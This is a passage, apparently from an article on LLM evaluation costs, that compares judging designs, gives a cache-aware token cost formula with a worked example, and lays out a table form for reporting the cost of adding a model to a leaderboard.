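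Few evaluators would write 2,030 questions by hand. Selecting Arena-Hard's 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena's data cost roughly $1 per prompt. At that price, the panel costs $1,660, the single judge $2,153 and peer judging $2,843, while the arena with careful voters still costs $1,492.

Expensive agent runs, like expensive questions, can make a panel cheaper than a single judge. If each run costs $3.26 and the judges read only short reports, separating the two models would cost $13,275 with a single judge and $9,932 with the panel, even if the tasks were free. For short chat answers to existing questions, adding judges raises the cost.

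### A form for reporting the cost

Errors in published costs can be larger than the differences between designs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard listed one 50-task run at $489.29. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated it from the token logs and got $41.76, and they attribute the difference to the way cached tokens were counted. Their formula separates four kinds of tokens:

cost = (I − R − W) × input price + R × read price + W × write price + O × output price

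I is all the input, R the part the provider read from its cache, W the part it wrote to the cache, and O the output. Suppose an agent using GPT-6.2 Astra has 1 million input tokens, of which 900,000 are cache reads and 50,000 are cache writes, and 20,000 output tokens. Per million tokens, reads cost $0.40 and writes that last 30 minutes cost $10, so the task costs $2.06. It would cost $8.80 if all the input were charged at the full price.

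A model's name doesn't determine the price either. GPT-6.2 Astra's input costs $4 per million tokens in OpenAI's cheapest service tier and $24 in its fastest. Logged token counts solve this problem. The software behind *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks for agents, already uses them to compute comparable dollar costs.

The form below shows the entries for adding the 65th model with one judge.

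| Entry | Example | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | One model added to a leaderboard of 64 | Compare it only with costs for the same job |
| Models, judge and scaffold | Exact version names; no scaffold | Look for each version on the provider's price list |
| Judgments | 100 questions × 1 judge × 1 order = 100 | Multiply the three numbers |
| Generation tokens: input, cache reads, cache writes, output | 10,000 / 0 / 0 / 50,000 | Divide by 100 answers to get the average length |
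| Judging tokens, in the same order | 140,000 / 0 / 0 / 20,000, with no hidden reasoning | Divide by 100 judgments to get 1,400 in and 200 out |
| Prices, tier and date | $8 input, $40 output, standard tier, November 21, 2026 | Compare with the provider's list for that date |
| Generation and judging cost | $2.08 + $1.92 = $4.00 | Multiply tokens by prices |
| Amount billed, before and after credits | $4.00 / $4.00 | Ask about any gap from the line above |
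| Failed and repeated calls | 0 | Compare the number of calls with the number of judgments |
| One-off costs and models sharing them | $1,602.08 over 64 models | Divide to get $25.03 per model |
| Unpaid work | None | Multiply the hours by a stated wage |
| Smallest difference it can reliably detect | Two models at 72% to 28% | Recalculate it from the number of questions |
| Costs left out | Staff time, software and hosting | Check that rival designs leave out the same items |
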